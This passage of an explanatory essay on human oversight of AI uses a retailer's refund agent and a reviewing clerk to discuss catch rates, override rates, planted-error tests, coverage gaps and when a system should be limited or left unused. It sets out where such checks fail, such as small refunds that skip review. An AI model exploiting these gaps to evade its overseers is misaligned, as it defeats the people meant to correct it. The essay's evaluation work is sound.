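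She could review fewer actions instead. Suppose software picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, and these include eight of the ten bad ones. If her catch rate and false-stop rate stay the same, each review now averts £6.40 on average and still costs about £2. But the other two bad actions go through unreviewed.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to select cases. The AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting the person's choice in this way has improved accuracy on some tasks.

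People who have to select which cases to check may not choose the most useful ones. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses, concentrating on borderline marks, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Enjoyable tests may keep a reviewer motivated, but there is no particular reason to expect more errors in them.

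The formula can undervalue review because it treats every action separately. If one duplicate payment leads the clerk to discover a faulty update, catching that payment may prevent thousands of losses. The formula can also overvalue review because it keeps her catch rate at 80% however rare errors become, although attention tends to fade when there is little to find.

### When review is worth having anyway

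The result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. An employer may assign a low loss to wrongly rejecting a good applicant because it never finds out how well she would have done the job. A more accurate figure solves part of the problem, but some people's claims do not depend on the average case. The widow with the late kettle wants somebody to consider her reasons, and telling her that most refusals are correct would be a poor answer.

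The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, including fairness and accountability. Manheim and Homewood, in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that law and governance sometimes require a person to be accountable, and that even meaningful oversight does not guarantee this. For example, an anonymous night-shift worker might catch nearly every error but be unable to explain any decision to a customer.

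These reasons support a review only if the reviewer can do what the reasons require. Someone who clicks through 250 refusals an hour gives the widow no more consideration than the agent did. Reviewing everything can also harm other people. At the lower error rate, about 500 customers with valid refunds would wait so that the clerk could stop eight bad payments.

A better arrangement for many refusals is to have a person review them when customers appeal. Wrong refusals are probably more common among appeals than among all refusals, so this review may pass the cost test. It will not help customers who give up or do not know they can appeal, so the retailer should also check a sample of uncontested refusals.

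### Override rates and undetected errors

An override rate is easy to calculate from a log, but by itself it shows little about whether a reviewer is stopping the right actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are bad. A reviewer who stops 575 actions and catches 80 of the bad ones has an override rate of 5.75%, the same as a reviewer who stops 575 at random and catches about six.

The override rate can also depend on how the organisation treats its reviewers. Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system to feel "needed", while people who have to file a report after each override may leave errors alone. A sudden change in the rate is more informative than its level. If overrides of toaster refunds double the day after an update, someone should investigate those refund decisions.

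To estimate the reviewer's catch rate, the retailer has to search for bad actions among those she let through. Those 9,425 actions include 20 bad ones, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one on average and has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding no bad actions in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that she misses nothing.

### Planted errors, reaction times and joint results

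Planted errors avoid this search because the retailer knows where they are, but the retailer needs a lot of them. If the clerk catches eight out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. But 100 planted errors may make her more alert than she is in an ordinary week. To measure how often she wrongly stops valid refunds, the retailer also needs to include some that look suspicious.

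The time a person takes to intervene matters because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, supervision fails when harm arrives before the supervisor can understand the problem and react. The retailer should measure this time from when the fault begins, not from when the clerk notices it. Even then, an average can mislead. If the clerk stops five faults in ten seconds each and never notices another five, her average is still ten seconds.

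Joint performance is the measure closest to what the retailer wants to know, provided that the test compares the clerk and the agent working together with each working alone on the same cases. The choice of cases can decide the result, because a test full of ordinary kettle refunds barely measures how well they handle recalls. A simple accuracy score also counts a wrong £30 refund and dangerous advice about faulty wiring as equal mistakes. And if whoever wrote the answer key misunderstood the law in the same way as the agent, the clerk's correct answers on that point will be marked wrong.

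Tests of this kind take skill and money. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance checks to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific setting. Experiments provide stronger evidence, but they require people who know how to run user studies. Checklists are much cheaper. For example, one item in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. That is the right question, but the presence of a stop button is not enough evidence to tick the box.

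### Making the case in writing

Manheim and Homewood place the burden of proof on the developer or deployer. It must argue that its supervision is sufficient for the risks, and a statement that there is a human in the loop does not count as an argument. They provide a form for describing each method of supervision, which the retailer might fill in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Clerk's payment check |
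| Timing and type | During use; human control |
| Risks it addresses | Duplicate payments and refunds outside the policy |
| Human involvement | One clerk approves every payment above £100, from nine to five |
| Conditions for it to work | No more than 60 payments an hour; a hold takes effect within a second |
| Ways it can fail | The clerk gets tired; an update changes the agent's behaviour |
| Review plan | A monthly test, and another after each update |

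Writing this down makes some gaps easier to spot. The check is supposed to prevent duplicate payments, but a duplicate £30 refund never reaches the clerk. The form also leaves unclear what happens to a £900 refund at six in the evening.

For organisations without a better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose 40% of faulty payments reach the clerk, she notices 80% of those, and she stops or recovers 90% of the ones she notices. Her check then stops or recovers 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%, of all faulty payments. Training that raised detection to 90% would increase this only to 32%, whereas doubling coverage would increase it to 58%. The gain from doubling coverage would be smaller in practice, because a clerk with twice as many payments to check will probably notice a smaller share of the faults. The measure also ignores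 valid payments that she blocks, so she could get a perfect score by blocking every payment.

### Five levels of maturity

Manheim and Homewood also adapt part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model to rate how an organisation manages its supervision:

1. It has not defined its risks or shown how its controls address them, and it publishes nothing about them.
2. It publicises some safeguards but has only a patchy view of the risks, and the safeguards miss important ones.
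3. It publicly and correctly matches risks to methods of supervision, but does not monitor all the important risks.
4. It also analyses trade-offs and publishes its safeguards along with the model, but covers only some stages of the system's life or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new uses, risks and changes.

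At level 1, they would treat any controls as "safety-washing", which gives false assurance. This seems harsh on a small shop whose clerk catches nearly everything but has never written anything down. They defend this by saying that outsiders cannot tell her from a clerk who catches nothing. That is a good reason for outsiders to withhold trust, but not to think her work is worthless.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The levels describe how a company manages risk but set no minimum catch rate, so a company could have excellent documents and a clerk who catches 20% of errors. Good monitoring should reveal the problem, but a buyer or regulator should still ask for the catch rate. A retailer may also be unwise to publish everything, since fraudsters could exploit the fact that nobody checks payments below £100. For claims about particular risks, Manheim and Homewood accept external review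 as an alternative to publication, which suits the retailer better.

The case also needs updating when people start to use the system differently, even if the software hasn't changed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on someone inside to take over in heavy rain. This may work when the passengers are adults who can drive, but it fails if parents start using the car to send children to school alone.

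### When to limit the system or leave it unused

Some systems need little supervision. Manheim and Homewood suggest that a text adventure game may be one, since its underlying models already have safeguards and the game adds little risk. They want developers to justify this conclusion, because it is easy to call entertainment harmless without thinking. In other cases, it is enough to correct errors afterward. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers the fraud in time.

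When harm is hard to reverse and comes too fast for a person to prevent, designers have to limit the system beforehand. They can do so only if they know enough about its behaviour and surroundings to say what it must not do.

Lack of understanding, as when developers cannot tell what a code change will do, is a separate obstacle that more time may not remove. According to Manheim and Homewood, further review can correct ordinary human mistakes but cannot give reviewers an understanding they lack.

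The organisation then has to reduce what it asks the system to do. The hospital can stop using its tool for patients who have had brain surgery and keep it for everyone else. The retailer can let its agent draft a recall notice but not send it, or pay small refunds but not change the policy.

A limit or a shutdown also needs a safe alternative. Air traffic controllers cannot pause aircraft while someone investigates a fault. Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Insulin pumps that adjust doses automatically are harder to make safe, because they often work while their users are asleep. A sleeping patient can intervene only if an alarm wakes her, and the alarm may fail if the sensor is inaccurate or the battery runs out. That is a serious weakness, but a night without automatic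 adjustment also has dangers, so a doctor should compare the two risks before rejecting the pump.

The deployer should leave the system unused when the possible harm is unacceptable, no person can prevent it in time, and nobody can specify limits that would. The deployer should not need proof that a disaster will happen before deciding this, because the deployer is the one claiming that its arrangement is adequate. Manheim and Homewood think many proposed autonomous systems may fall into this group because the systems could create risks nobody has thought of, and caution against relying on oversight or control to make them safe.

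Some uses may remain unacceptable even if supervision works. Gaube and colleagues mention scholars who question whether meaningful human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible. These scholars object to the operator's role itself, so a high catch rate would not resolve their objection.
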